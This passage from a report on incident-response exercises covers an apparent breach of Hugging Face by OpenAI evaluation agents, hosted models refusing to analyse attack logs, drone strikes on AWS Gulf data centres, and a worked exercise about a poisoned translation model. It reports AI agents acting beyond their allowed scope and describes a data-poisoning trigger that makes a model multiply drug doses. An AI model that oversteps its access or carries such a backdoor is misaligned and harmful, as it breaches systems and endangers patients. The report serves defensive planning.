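OpenAI was still working on other changes when it published its report. It was developing tools to halt evaluations across the company by type of agent or task, and a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers a page. It also planned to define which behaviours require escalation, which teams must join the response, and who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve restoration. The shutdown tools address a weakness, since OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, then found another saved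 version on 29 July and had to shut that down too.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors after the breach, when it already knew what kind of behaviour to look for. Its staff had also received an alert in June, two weeks before the breach, and let the agents continue. A surprise drill would be better evidence, because it would also test what the staff do after the page.

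Nobody independent has published a review of the response. The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI validate key findings. The research organisations METR (2026) and Redwood Research examined the agents' behaviour, mostly between 7 and 13 July, and estimated that roughly 1,200 agents were involved. Their review did not cover OpenAI's investigation or planned repairs. Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI a subpoena, so more may emerge through the courts.

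OpenAI has since dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and given its duties to other groups, according to an AI-written summary, OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The effect on incident response is uncertain, but any emergency contact list OpenAI drew up before August probably needs checking.

### The models that refused to help

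Hugging Face had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. At one minute per event, an analyst would need more than seven working weeks to read it. The team therefore gave the records to leading AI models run by commercial providers. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish a responder from an attacker.

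The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. AI agents built on it reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attacker had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. Running the model locally also kept the attack records, and the credentials in them, inside the company.

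The providers had good reason to be careful. A hosted model receives the text of a request, but the provider usually can't check who sent it or why. If the model analysed working attack code for anyone who claimed to be defending a network, attackers would make the same claim. trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* also notes this weakness. Hugging Face said that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models, and it passed its feedback to the providers.

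An obvious compromise is to check customers' identities in advance. After the incident, OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for approved defenders, and encouraged others to apply. This helps only organisations that join before they need it. They must also still send stolen credentials and attack records to an outside company, and in this case that company's models had carried out the attack. Lee argues that an exception process is no substitute for a model that the team has already tested.

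Running a model on the responders' own machines has drawbacks too. It requires suitable hardware and staff experienced in running AI models, and Hugging Face had both. A commenter on the disclosure said four of Nvidia's small desktop AI computers would be enough for a small company, but a company should test this before relying on it. The model's accuracy is also uncertain. Lee describes records polluted with the agents' own monologues and invented evidence, and Hugging Face has not published an error rate for the analysis. The records could also contain a prompt injection. Before using such a model in an emergency, a team should test it on old incident records with known answers to see what it gets wrong.

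### Turning the incident into injects

Most exercises assume an attacker who wants to do harm. IANS recommends updating them for agents that pursue legitimate goals in unintended ways. Each of the injects below could come from such an agent and would suit any company that runs or evaluates AI agents.

| What went wrong or proved difficult | Inject | What observers record |
|---|---|---|
| Weak signals stayed below the threshold | At 03:00 on a Saturday, three minor alerts arrive from different systems | Time until a person links them |
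| Staff accepted an alarm as part of a test | An AI evaluation triggers a security alert, and its owner says that this is normal | Who decides whether to stop it, and on what evidence |
| One team's knowledge did not reach another | Before play starts, a researcher outside the response team learns that he saw the same behaviour a month ago | Whether anyone asks him, and when |
| OpenAI resumed work too early | Two days after a successful repair, the activity returns by another route | What the team had checked before resuming |
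| Harmless code looked malicious | Forty servers contain suspicious files that may be left over from a test | Whether staff rebuild or investigate, and the age of the clean images |
| An old key still worked | An administrator account appears that nobody created | Whether the team replaces the keys that create credentials as well as the credentials |
| Hosted models refused the records | The usual AI model declines to analyse the attack log | Time until another model gives checked results, and where the data went |
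| Two companies had parts of the same evidence | A customer asks about its data, and its server name is in the attack log | Whether the players compare records with the customer |
| A withdrawn model was still running | A week after the shutdown, someone finds another active copy | Whether a complete list of running copies exists |

In CISA's 2024 exercise, officials joined late and knew too little. The inject about the researcher instead gives one person important information, and he may not realise that it matters. The facilitator should not prompt him, because nobody prompted the team at OpenAI.

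In a discussion, players will say that they would answer a page on Saturday night, so the organisers should send a real one. The inject about a false repair should run across at least two sessions, because players who see an hour left on the timetable will guess that the story isn't over. Well-informed players may recognise the plot. Mitiga, which sells attack-detection software, describes in *Hugging Face Agentic Attack* how it modelled the incident against its own platform. Organisers can keep the decisions and change the details, for instance by having the agents break in through a supplier's account.

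Organisers can rehearse the refusal with a real model and little effort. They take the log of an old penetration test, remove any live credentials and ask the response team to have an AI model summarise it by the end of the day. If the hosted model refuses, the team has to find another, get permission to use it and install it on a machine with enough memory. It is better to do this in an exercise than during an intrusion.

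## The 2026 strikes on Gulf data centres and exercises for physical attack

Hugging Face could rebuild a third of its infrastructure from clean images because its machines still worked. Four months earlier, Iranian drones had damaged three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. Clean images cannot restore service in a burnt building without power. Amazon at first expected the repairs to take hours, but in September it announced that some customers' data was permanently lost. Some customers' plans to recover by moving to a second site nearby failed because the attack reached that site too.

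### Six months of changing estimates

Iran was retaliating for a joint US-Israeli military campaign. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed the strikes and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military. Drones directly hit two of the sites, both in the UAE. A nearby strike damaged the third, in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

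AWS, Amazon's cloud business, divides each region into availability zones, which are groups of one or more data centres with their own power and network connections. The UAE region has three. According to AWS's public incident log (2026), the first strike came at about 16:30 local time on Sunday 1 March. It started a fire, and the fire department shut off both the mains power and the backup generators. Water from the firefighting did further damage at some sites. At about 10:00 the next morning a second UAE zone began to fail, and within minutes AWS was investigating errors in Bahrain as well. The third UAE zone kept running, but for a time customers could not start new machines anywhere in the region.

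| Date in 2026 | AWS's estimate of the repair time | AWS's advice to customers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Several hours | Use the other zones in the UAE |
| 2 March | At least a day | Restore from remote backups in another region, ideally in Europe |
| 3 March | None | Move all workloads out of the Middle East |
| 30 April | Several months | Move whatever is still accessible, and restore the rest from remote backups |
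| 15 September | Never, for data held only in Bahrain or in the first UAE zone hit | Ask AWS for help with moving |

AWS posted nothing publicly between 3 March and 30 April, and told affected customers it would write to them directly. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that a second zone in Bahrain failed during that period and took the whole region offline. AWS is still working on the other two UAE zones and has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. It says most customers had moved before they lost anything, but gives no figure for the rest.

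Recovery times taken from status pages would be badly wrong in this case. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a page from a company that tracks outages, lists the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April after 50 days. The database company MongoDB marked its own incident as resolved on 3 September to tidy up its status page, but explained in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that the problem was continuing.

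The changing estimates would make a good script for an exercise because they test whether players wait. A company with a recovery time objective of eight hours, and a move that takes six, has to decide within two hours of the outage. If its staff accept the provider's estimate of "several hours" and wait that long, they can no longer meet the objective by moving. It is better to set the deadline for moving in advance and keep to it whatever the provider expects.

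### Why a second site nearby may not help

Availability zones are close together so that a database can quickly get confirmation from a second site. Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so confirmation from a site 50 kilometres away can arrive in half a millisecond, while confirmation from 5,000 kilometres away takes at least 50 milliseconds. Many applications can't wait that long at every step, so companies tend to keep an exact copy nearby and a slightly older one far away, if they keep a distant copy at all.

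The nearby copy protects against accidents that affect one building at a time, such as a failed transformer, but much less against an enemy who can reach all the buildings. Suppose each of three zones has a 1 per cent chance of destruction in any year. If these risks are independent, the chance of losing at least two zones in the same year is about 0.03 per cent. Now suppose the whole risk comes from a war, which has a 2 per cent chance of breaking out in any year and in which the enemy has a 50 per cent chance of destroying each zone. Each zone's own risk is still 1 per cent, but the chance of losing at least two is also 1 per cent, more than 30 times higher than if the risks were independent.

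AWS had designed S3, its main storage service, to survive the total loss of one zone. S3 ran normally after the first strike, but errors rose steeply when a second zone failed. By 3 March customers could save and read new files, but reading many older files depended on repairs to the buildings. An AI company in that position could have recorded its users' requests but been unable to load the model needed to answer them.

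The cause of the outage also affected where customers should have moved. For about five hours AWS described a "localized power issue", and it did not mention drones until about 36 hours after the first strike. Moving to another zone nearby is sensible after a power fault, but in an air campaign that zone may be hit too. A customer who followed the early advice and moved into the wrong UAE zone had about 17 hours before it also failed. AWS soon mentioned other regions as an alternative, but it did not plainly advise customers to leave until two zones were down. Like Hugging Face, these customers could recover without knowing who the attacker was, but they needed to know that it was an attack.

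Failover depends on tools that the same attack can disable. For more than 13 hours, some AWS customers could not detach public internet addresses from failed machines, which they had to do to send users to replacements. AWS fixed this only about four hours before the second zone began to fail. That failure disrupted the management console and command-line tools that customers would have used to move again. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) reports that the company, which manages traffic between applications, tried to move its service to other zones in Bahrain on 2 March, but critical AWS services there did not respond. Later that day Kong got a read-only copy running, so customers could download their settings but not change them.

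Customers in Bahrain had more warning. On 2 March, at least four weeks before the second zone failed, AWS began urging them to copy data to other regions. After that zone failed, according to MongoDB, its customers' databases there could not be moved, backed up or restored. The organisers of an exercise could test this slower kind of failure by announcing that one site is damaged, letting everyone go back to work, and declaring the whole region lost a few weeks later. They would then check what the company had copied in the meantime.

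### Why AI services are harder to move

AWS has not mentioned AI chips or interrupted training runs in its public notices, so the strikes are mainly evidence about cloud computing in general. But AI services also went down. In mid-November the log still listed Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models, and SageMaker, which they use to build and train their own, as disrupted in the UAE.

Moving a large AI workload to another country is harder than moving a website, partly because of the amount of data. Suppose a company is training a model with a trillion parameters. The weights might take up 2 terabytes. A checkpoint, which contains the weights and everything else needed to resume training, might take up 14 terabytes, and the training data 1,000 terabytes. Over a line that carries 10 gigabits per second, the weights take about 27 minutes to copy, the checkpoint about three hours,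 and the data more than nine days. In the 17 hours or so between the two UAE failures, the company could have copied the weights and the checkpoint abroad, but only about 6 per cent of the training data. Because each checkpoint takes about three hours to send on that line, the company's recovery point objective for training also can't be much shorter than that.

A copy of the weights in Frankfurt is of little use without chips to run it on. On the day of the first strike, AWS warned that customers might have to wait for certain types of machine, or choose another type, because so many were moving into the remaining zones. Justin Copie, who runs the Amazon partner Innovative Solutions, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity for running AI models is. He was arguing for Amazon to keep building, which would benefit his business, but AWS's warning supports his claim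 about scarcity. A company that has not reserved capacity elsewhere will have to compete for it with everyone else who is leaving.

Ordinary data centres are a poor substitute for AI data centres. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College write in an analysis published by West Point's Modern War Institute that a rack of AI chips needs over 100 kilowatts, against 5 to 15 for a rack of conventional processors. A hall built for 100 conventional racks at 10 kilowatts each therefore has power for ten AI racks at most, and it may need a major refit to cool them. They also write that running a finished model takes about half the power of a training facility. This suggests restoring service to users before resuming training.

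The law can prevent a customer from moving data even when the move is technically possible. AWS suggested that customers move to regions in Europe, the United States or Asia, depending on where they were allowed to hold data. A bank whose regulator requires all copies to stay in Bahrain could not have followed that advice, and AWS has only one region there. It would need a second provider inside the country, or emergency permission to send the data abroad. Inviting the regulator to the exercise would help, because only the regulator can say whether the bank could get permission and how long it would take.

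### Exercises for long and combined disruption

Most exercises in earlier sections end within days, and their scenarios usually leave the buildings intact. A few American exercises cover longer or more physical disruption, though their public descriptions do not mention AI computing as a target.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, held a classified tabletop exercise about a prolonged cyber conflict in December 2024 at its campus in McLean, Virginia. More than 200 people from 70 organisations took part, according to MITRE's *5 Steps to Prepare Critical Infrastructure for a Cyber War* (2025). SANS, in the announcement of a talk on the results, adds that the exercise covered five metropolitan areas and included emergency managers and companies from pipelines, electricity, IT, communications and rail. The organisers focused on how these sectors depend on one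 another.

That emphasis is right for AI infrastructure, because a data centre can survive the first week of a conflict and still fail in the second. During a blackout it runs on diesel generators and needs fuel deliveries when its tanks run low. The fuel depot needs electricity for its pumps, and the drivers need a telephone network that may itself rely on the data centre. A data-centre operator running an exercise alone would probably assume that the diesel arrives.

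MITRE's *Past is Prologue* calls for a "civil defense mindset", in which the country prepares for long failures of essential services, and recommends five steps for infrastructure owners. The exercise remains classified, so outsiders can't compare the recommendations with what the players did, or tell how long any service took to return. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law held a smaller tabletop on how much disruption a capable state could cause if it acted without constraints. Its report, *Examining Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity and Resilience*, draws conclusions about state threats and information sharing.

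GridEx, the largest grid security exercise in North America, includes simulated physical attacks. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, runs it every two years. The 2023 exercise tested the measures needed to restore the grid after a severe cyber and physical attack, and drew more than 15,000 participants from about 250 organisations, according to NERC's *GridEx VII Report Highlights Further Action to Enhance Grid Resilience*. In November 2025 more than 370 organisations took part, according to the American Public Power Association. They tested their own emergency plans at the same time over two days, and a tabletop exercise followed on the third day.

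RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* reports that the 2025 scenario included a sporting event, drones and military threats. NERC published its lessons on 2 March 2026, the day after the first drone hit Amazon's site in the UAE. The planners had evidently picked a realistic threat. NERC advises the electricity industry, governments and other infrastructure sectors on how to respond to cyber and physical attacks on the grid. A data centre operator could use this advice to judge when power might return, but would still have to plan the recovery of its own machines.

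An event in July 2026 suggests that the scenario should now include data centres to protect the grid as well. On 22 July, without any attack, data centres in Northern Virginia disconnected from the grid, removing 3.8 gigawatts of demand, roughly the output of four large nuclear reactors. The grid operator, PJM, called it the largest event of its kind in its history and is considering "ride-through" standards, which would require large users to stay connected through brief disturbances (Howland, 2026, *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*). Data centres typically switch to their own power when the voltage dips. This is sensible for each one, but when dozens do it together, the grid suddenly has far too much supply. An attacker who damaged a single substation might set off the same reaction.

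Registration for the next GridEx was open by October 2026, according to Gate 15 (2026), and on the usual schedule the exercise will take place in 2027. The organisers could simulate several gigawatts of data centres disconnecting from the grid in the first hour, with their operators asking to reconnect in the third. Grid operators would then have to decide who gets power back first, and data-centre operators would learn whether they were on the priority list.

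### Who should protect data centres

Vogt and Kollars call data centres "key terrain", ground that gives an advantage to whoever holds it, and want military planners to work out how to defend them. They argue that the sites are attractive targets because they are large, expensive and impossible to move, they depend on local power, water and cables, and one strike harms every organisation that relies on them. Iran also seems to consider them attractive targets. About a month after the strikes on Amazon, an attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and Iran then declared 18 technology companies legitimate targets. Vogt and Kollars both design wargames about infrastructure and conflict, so they know the subject well, but their article does not estimate the cost of the defence or say who should provide it.

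Official status as critical infrastructure offers more modest protection. Britain gave data centres this status in September 2024 and promised them more government support in preparing for and recovering from emergencies. The status could give a data centre priority for diesel, repair crews and electricity, which would shorten many outages. It would have done little for a data centre that drones set on fire, unless it had also brought air defences.

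The alternative is to accept that some sites will be lost and to spread the work over many. The Gulf strikes support this approach fairly well. Fortune (2026) reported that the disruption was local and limited, whereas earlier software failures at AWS had caused outages around the world. AWS says that most customers recovered in other regions. But the industry is concentrating capacity in very large campuses. The Modern War Institute analysis lists planned campuses of 11 gigawatts in Texas and 9 in Utah. Concentration suits the largest training runs because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly.

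Spare capacity is also expensive, and its cost depends on how many sites an enemy might hit at once. A company with two equal sites must buy twice the chips it needs to survive the loss of one. With five equal sites, it needs only 25 per cent extra to survive the loss of one, but 67 per cent extra to survive the loss of any two. While chips are scarce, few companies will leave that many idle. A cheaper compromise would be to run training or other postponable work on the spare chips and agree in advance to stop it when a site is lost.

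The UAE is considering a third approach, building data centres underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. This would protect the chips and stored data, which are the hardest things to replace. The power lines, cooling equipment and cables would still be partly above ground, so an attack could interrupt service for a few weeks, but that is much better than losing the chips and data permanently.

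All of these cost money, and it isn't obvious who should pay. Amazon cannot run its own air defences in another country. Taxpayers may object to defending the property of a company that plans to spend $220 billion on infrastructure in 2026. If the Revolutionary Guard's explanation is sincere, Amazon's work for the US military also put civilian customers at risk, such as a bank in Bahrain that had no say in that work. Customers are partly responsible too, because AWS could not restore data they had stored nowhere else. That seems a little harsh on those who had paid for the usual protection of spreading their data over several zones in Bahrain. On the first day of the strikes, AWS was still saying that customers in the UAE who ran their applications across several zones were unaffected.

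Moving abroad exchanges one risk for another. Vogt and Kollars note that China might try to seize intact the AI data centres being built in southern Taiwan, or press Malaysia to deny American companies access to those in Johor. In either case the owner would lose the computing without any damage to the building. The owner could restart the service elsewhere from a copy, but the original weights, customer records and access keys might still be on machines that someone else controls. An exercise about a captured data centre would therefore need to start before the site is lost, while the staff can still decide what to erase.

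## A worked exercise: restoring a compromised AI service

Before planners can write an exercise about a captured data centre, they have to know which of the resulting losses would harm its owner most. The same question is a good starting point for any scenario. STPA-Sec (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security) is an engineering method for working from an unacceptable loss to the mistakes and attacks that could cause it.

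### From losses to attacks

Young and Leveson (2013), in *Systems thinking for safety and security*, adapted the method from accident prevention. Security analysts often start with a list of threats. Young and Leveson wanted them to look first at how the system itself makes a loss possible, because many different threats may exploit the same weakness. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides the underlying method into four steps:

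1. List the losses that the people with a stake in the system can't accept. Then list the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions.
2. Map who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back to them.
3. For each order that a person or program can give, find the circumstances in which it would lead to a hazard. The handbook calls these "unsafe control actions".
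4. Work out why each of them might happen. In the security version, this includes how an attacker could cause it.

The handbook tells analysts to keep a harmful action on the list even if a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may fail. This is a good rule for recovery exercises because a backup is also a safeguard. But the method gives no probabilities, so planners still have to choose which scenario to rehearse. They can rank scenarios by how serious the loss would be, or estimate the attacker's expected gain as Colbert and colleagues do.

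*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) also starts from losses to design an AI data centre that could withstand a hostile state. Comer and Young removed every step and feature they could, which left fixed software, no networking, very few people on site and a service that is available only intermittently. A company might be able to train its models in such a data centre, but a hospital that needs a translation during a consultation could not use one. An owner who can tolerate delays also has more time to check a restored model.

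### Giving the method to the attackers

In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, a Carnegie Mellon University presentation, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) had attackers as well as defenders use the method. In their wargame, one person supervises a swarm of drones guarding a military base. An AI agent turns the person's instructions into missions, and a computer vision model looks for intruders.

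The blue team knew the system's design and used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks and choose defences. The red team had only an outsider's knowledge. It worked out what any such system would have to do, such as plan a route, avoid obstacles and recognise what to report, and then looked for ways to make each go wrong. It also listed the reconnaissance it would need before attacking.

Both teams named the same four losses but ranked them differently. The blue team put death and injury first and the loss of sensitive information last, while the red team put sensitive information first. The blue team also missed a hazard that the red team found, a drone becoming uncontrollable.

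The red team came up with 21 attacks, of which 20 were relevant to the system. The blue team had not anticipated 11 of them. Three attacks succeeded and seven partly succeeded. One successful attack exploited the drones' normal behaviour. Drones automatically investigate anything ambiguous, so an attacker can use a distraction to lure them away from the real intruders. The blue team had no defence against this.

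These outcomes seem to be judgements made on paper. For example, Walsh and colleagues concluded that only practical red teaming could settle whether patterned patches would hide people from the vision model. They also don't describe a comparison red team that used ordinary methods, so the wargame doesn't show that STPA-Sec finds more attacks. It does suggest that a careful blue team can miss about half of the attacks an independent red team thinks of, which is a good reason to have an independent red team.

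The wargame assessed whether each attack would succeed but did not cover recovery. Restoring a checkpoint and reopening a service also depend on someone giving an order, so planners can use the same four steps to find out how a recovery could go wrong.

### An invented company

Tolkwell is an invented company that trains a translation model and sells hospitals access to it. All its figures are illustrative. Hospitals use the model for live interpreting between doctors and patients, and for translating letters, which can wait a few days. Tolkwell trains the model continuously and releases a new version for live interpreting every two days. For letters, it uses a version from the previous month, which runs on separate machines.

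Tolkwell's recovery time objective for live interpreting is 24 hours. Tolkwell saves a checkpoint every 3 hours, so it has set a recovery point objective of 3 hours for training. To save space, a program deletes checkpoints when they are 100 hours old.

The losses that Tolkwell can't accept are harm to a patient from a wrong translation, a leak of medical conversations, hospitals left without interpreting, and the loss of months of training. The hazards include a tampered model in service, an outsider with access to conversations, and a shortage of clean checkpoints. A stolen password is left off the list because it would be a cause of a hazard, and the handbook warns that analysts who list causes at this stage tend to overlook others.

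The next step is to map who controls what. The research lead starts, stops and rolls back training. The release manager deploys and withdraws models based on test scores and complaints from hospitals. The platform team manages the machines and access keys. In an emergency, the incident commander can overrule all of them but may not know about the program that deletes checkpoints.

The handbook describes four ways in which an order can lead to a hazard, and Tolkwell has an example of each.

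| What goes wrong with the order | Example at Tolkwell | How an attacker could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The release manager leaves a tampered model in service | Make the errors rare enough to look like ordinary mistakes |
| It does harm | The storage program deletes the last clean checkpoint | Stay unnoticed for 100 hours |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The platform team reconnects rebuilt machines before replacing the access keys | Keep a second stolen key in reserve |
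| It stops too soon or lasts too long | Staff stop testing the restored model once the machines are ready | Attack before a busy week, when hospitals will press for the service |

The deletion of the last clean checkpoint resembles the attack that lured the drones away, because the storage program would be working as Tolkwell designed it. A team that looked only for malfunctions could easily miss the deletion.

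Following the Carnegie Mellon approach, Tolkwell would ask a few engineers outside the response team to write their own list of attacks without seeing this one. Attacks that appear only on their list make good injects, because the responders have probably not prepared for them.

Tolkwell's planners choose a scenario that combines several rows of the table. An attacker uses an engineer's stolen key to add false examples to the training data, and the model learns to multiply the dose by ten whenever a doctor mentions a certain drug. An analyst discovers the altered data 96 hours later, after Tolkwell has released two tampered versions of the model for live interpreting.

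### Eight injects

Tolkwell runs this as a functional exercise. The white cell moves the clock forward during long tasks, using times staff measured beforehand. Hour 0 is when the analyst reports the altered data.

| Hour | Inject | Decision it forces | What the white cell records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The analyst reports the altered data, and a hospital complains about a tenfold dose | Whether to stop live interpreting and training | Who gives the order, and after how many minutes |
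| 1 | A routine notice lists checkpoints that the storage program will delete within the hour | Whether to suspend deletion | Whether anyone reads the notice and acts in time |
| 2 | A research team is using all the spare machines | Whether to take them for checking the restored model | Who has the authority, and how long the handover takes |
| 3 | Checkpoints from 95 and 98 hours before the discovery both have valid digital signatures | Which one to restore | The reason the players give |
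| 4 | Logs show that the intruder had administrator rights over the login system | Whether to trust that system to issue new keys | Where the new keys come from, and whether an old key still works |
| 6 | The machines for letters have passed their checks, and 14,400 letters are waiting | Whether to reopen, and which letters to translate first | The players' estimate of when the queue will clear |
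| 12 | Cooling fails in one of the three halls that handle letters | Which work to refuse | The rule the players use, and the share they refuse |
| 20 | The rebuilt machines are ready, and the chief executive wants live interpreting back before the 24-hour deadline | Whether to reopen, offer an older model or miss the deadline | Who decides, and on what evidence |

The inject at hour 3 is meant to tempt players into restoring the wrong checkpoint. The older checkpoint is the known-good version. Restoring the newer one would save three hours of training, and its signature is genuine, but Tolkwell saved and signed it an hour after the tampering.

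The white cell should decide in advance what happens if the players miss something. If nobody suspends deletion by hour 2, the last clean checkpoint is deleted and the players have to go back to the previous month's version. If the white cell quietly restored the checkpoint to keep the exercise on schedule, it would hide the most important finding.

The shortage of spare machines is realistic. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a training cluster of 63 machines with 504 chips. Sixty of the machines were for training and only three were spares. Operators often kept the spares out of large training runs by giving them other work, mainly because they suspected problems with particular machines. A plan that counts on spare machines should therefore include checking that they are free and working.

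### How much training is lost

If tampering goes unnoticed for *d* hours and the company saves a checkpoint every *c* hours, the last clean checkpoint is between *d* and *d* + *c* hours old when the tampering is discovered. With *d* at 96 and *c* at 3, Tolkwell loses between 96 and 99 hours of training. In the scenario it loses 98, because the older checkpoint is 98 hours old. The recovery point objective of 3 hours is realistic for a crash, which staff notice almost at once, but far too optimistic for tampering.

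Lablup measured how much training time was lost to crashes. The usual interval between checkpoints was 2.23, 3.32 or 1.36 hours, depending on the phase of training, so Tolkwell's three-hour interval is plausible. Over the period studied, 23 runs ended abnormally and lost an average of 0.98 hours each, or 22.6 hours in total. A single case of tampering that went unnoticed for 96 hours would have caused a loss more than four times as large as all 23 combined.

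The wasted computing time also grows with the number of chips. *Checkmate* (2025) estimates that an average crash wastes 4,096 chip-hours when a company trains on about 16,000 chips and saves every 30 minutes. Losing 96 hours of work on the same chips would waste nearly 1.6 million chip-hours.

Saving more often helps with crashes but hardly at all with tampering. Engineers commonly estimate the best interval as √(2*δM*), where *δ* is the time it takes to save a checkpoint and *M* is the average time between failures. Lablup put these at 18 seconds and 56.2 hours for the main phase of training, which gives an interval of about 45 minutes. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) used a similar formula for a trillion-parameter model and reports saving every 48 minutes. If Tolkwell saved every 45 minutes instead of every 3 hours, the average loss from a crash would fall from 90 minutes to about 22,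 but the loss from tampering would still be at least 96 hours.

Tolkwell would benefit from detecting tampering sooner and keeping old checkpoints longer. Its 96-hour estimate may be optimistic. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports a median dwell time of 14 days for the intrusions that Google's Mandiant investigated in 2025, and 122 days for espionage cases. These figures cover intrusions in general, so they may not apply to altered training data, but Tolkwell deletes its checkpoints after just over four days.

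Keeping every checkpoint for 122 days would be expensive. The cluster that Lablup studied wrote about 1.3 terabytes per checkpoint. At eight checkpoints a day, that would take up about 1,260 terabytes, more than half of that cluster's storage. If the company kept every checkpoint for two weeks and then one a day, it would need about 285 terabytes. After a long intrusion, it might then have to go back up to a day further, which hardly matters if it has already lost months.

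The calculation assumes that training continued throughout the 96 hours, that nothing from that period is usable, and that the analyst can date the tampering exactly. If she could date it only to within a 24-hour window, Tolkwell would have to go back to the start of that window, up to a day earlier, and might no longer have a checkpoint from then. The scenario also assumes that the attacker left the checkpoints alone. Kutscher reports that ransomware groups now target backups and login systems, and recommends keeping backups in storage that nobody can alter, separate from the company's main login system.

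### How long restoration takes

The tasks resemble those at Hugging Face, with more time for checking the model.

| Task | Hours needed | Earliest start | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the service and shut the intruder out | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rebuild the machines | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Replace the credentials | 12 | 2 | 14 |
| Check the weights | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Test the model's behaviour | 24 | 10 | 34 |

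If Tolkwell waits for the rebuilt machines before checking the model, restoration takes 2 + 18 + 8 + 24 = 52 hours. Replacing the credentials adds no time because staff can do it during the rebuild. If staff also check and test the model on clean spare machines during the rebuild, restoration takes 2 + 8 + 24 = 34 hours. That is 18 hours faster but still ten hours over the objective.

Faster rebuilding would not help, because the rebuilt machines already wait 14 hours for the tests to finish. Even if the same people had to rebuild the machines and then replace the credentials, they would finish at hour 32. The company has to shorten the checks, and there are several ways to try:

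- **Start the behaviour tests at hour 2, alongside the weight check.** Restoration then takes 26 hours, which is still too long, and the tests are wasted if the weights turn out to be wrong.
- **Split the behaviour tests across twice as many machines.** If this halves the testing time, restoration takes 22 hours. It works only if the machines are the bottleneck, rather than the people who read the answers.
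- **Use the previous month's version for a while.** Tolkwell could put it on the rebuilt machines at hour 20 and meet the objective with a somewhat worse model, provided that somebody has confirmed that it is clean and good enough for consultations.

The previous month's version seems the best choice for the first day, because nobody has to cut the tests short to use it. Tolkwell can also accept a longer objective for the latest model. CoSAI advises companies to standardise their fallback modes and clarify who may disable or roll back a model. Doing so would make the decision at hour 20 much easier.

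Signatures could shorten the weight check. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks* (2025) describes guidance on signing models so that users can verify their authenticity and integrity. As the inject at hour 3 shows, staff would still have to determine whether the model was sound when Tolkwell signed it.

Recovery takes 34 hours if the spare machines are free and clean, different people can do the parallel tasks, and the checkpoint passes every test. If the checkpoint fails at the end, staff must check and test an earlier one, which takes another 32 hours and brings the total to 66. If there is a 20 per cent chance of this happening once, recovery takes about 40 hours on average. Loading the model adds a little more time. On the cluster that Lablup studied, loading a checkpoint and the training data took 33 minutes on average.

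Training takes longer to recover than the service. If it resumes at hour 34 from the checkpoint that was 98 hours old at discovery, and runs at its previous speed, it will regain the lost progress by hour 132, five and a half days after the discovery. Staff must remove the altered examples before training resumes.

### How long the backlog lasts

Letters keep arriving while the service is off, so the disruption continues after it reopens. If Tolkwell's machines can translate 3,000 letters an hour and hospitals send 2,400, the service normally runs at 80 per cent of capacity. A 6-hour outage leaves 14,400 letters waiting. Tolkwell can clear only 600 of these an hour while keeping up with new arrivals, so it needs 24 hours to clear the queue.

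In general, after an outage of *T* hours at utilisation *u*, clearing the backlog takes *T* × *u*/(1 − *u*) hours. The result rises steeply as machines get busier:

| Utilisation | Time to clear a 6-hour outage | Time to clear a 34-hour outage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 hours | 34 hours |
| 80% | 24 hours | 136 hours |
| 90% | 54 hours | 306 hours |

Tolkwell therefore benefits greatly from running the letters on separate machines with an older model. If it had stopped the letters for the full 34 hours, the backlog would have lasted more than five days after reopening.

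The formula assumes that letters arrive at a steady rate, that hospitals don't withdraw them, and that all the machines return at once. It doesn't apply to live interpreting, because a doctor won't keep a patient waiting until the next day. Those requests go to human interpreters or go unmet.

The cooling failure at hour 12 cuts the capacity for letters by a third, to 2,000 an hour, while 2,400 arrive each hour. Tolkwell has to refuse one sixth of new letters just to stop the queue from growing, and 10,800 are still waiting from the earlier outage. To shrink that backlog, it has to refuse more than a sixth, so it needs to know which letters are urgent. Players who think the outage is over by hour 12 will probably get this wrong.

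### The findings and the retest

Suppose the exercise goes reasonably well. The release manager stops live interpreting within 12 minutes, and the platform team replaces the credentials in 11 hours. The white cell records both as strengths in the after-action report and lists five things to fix. CoSAI wants each corrective action to have an owner and a deadline, and Tolkwell adds a retest with a pass mark.

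| Finding | Repair, owner and deadline | Retest and pass mark |
|---|---|---|
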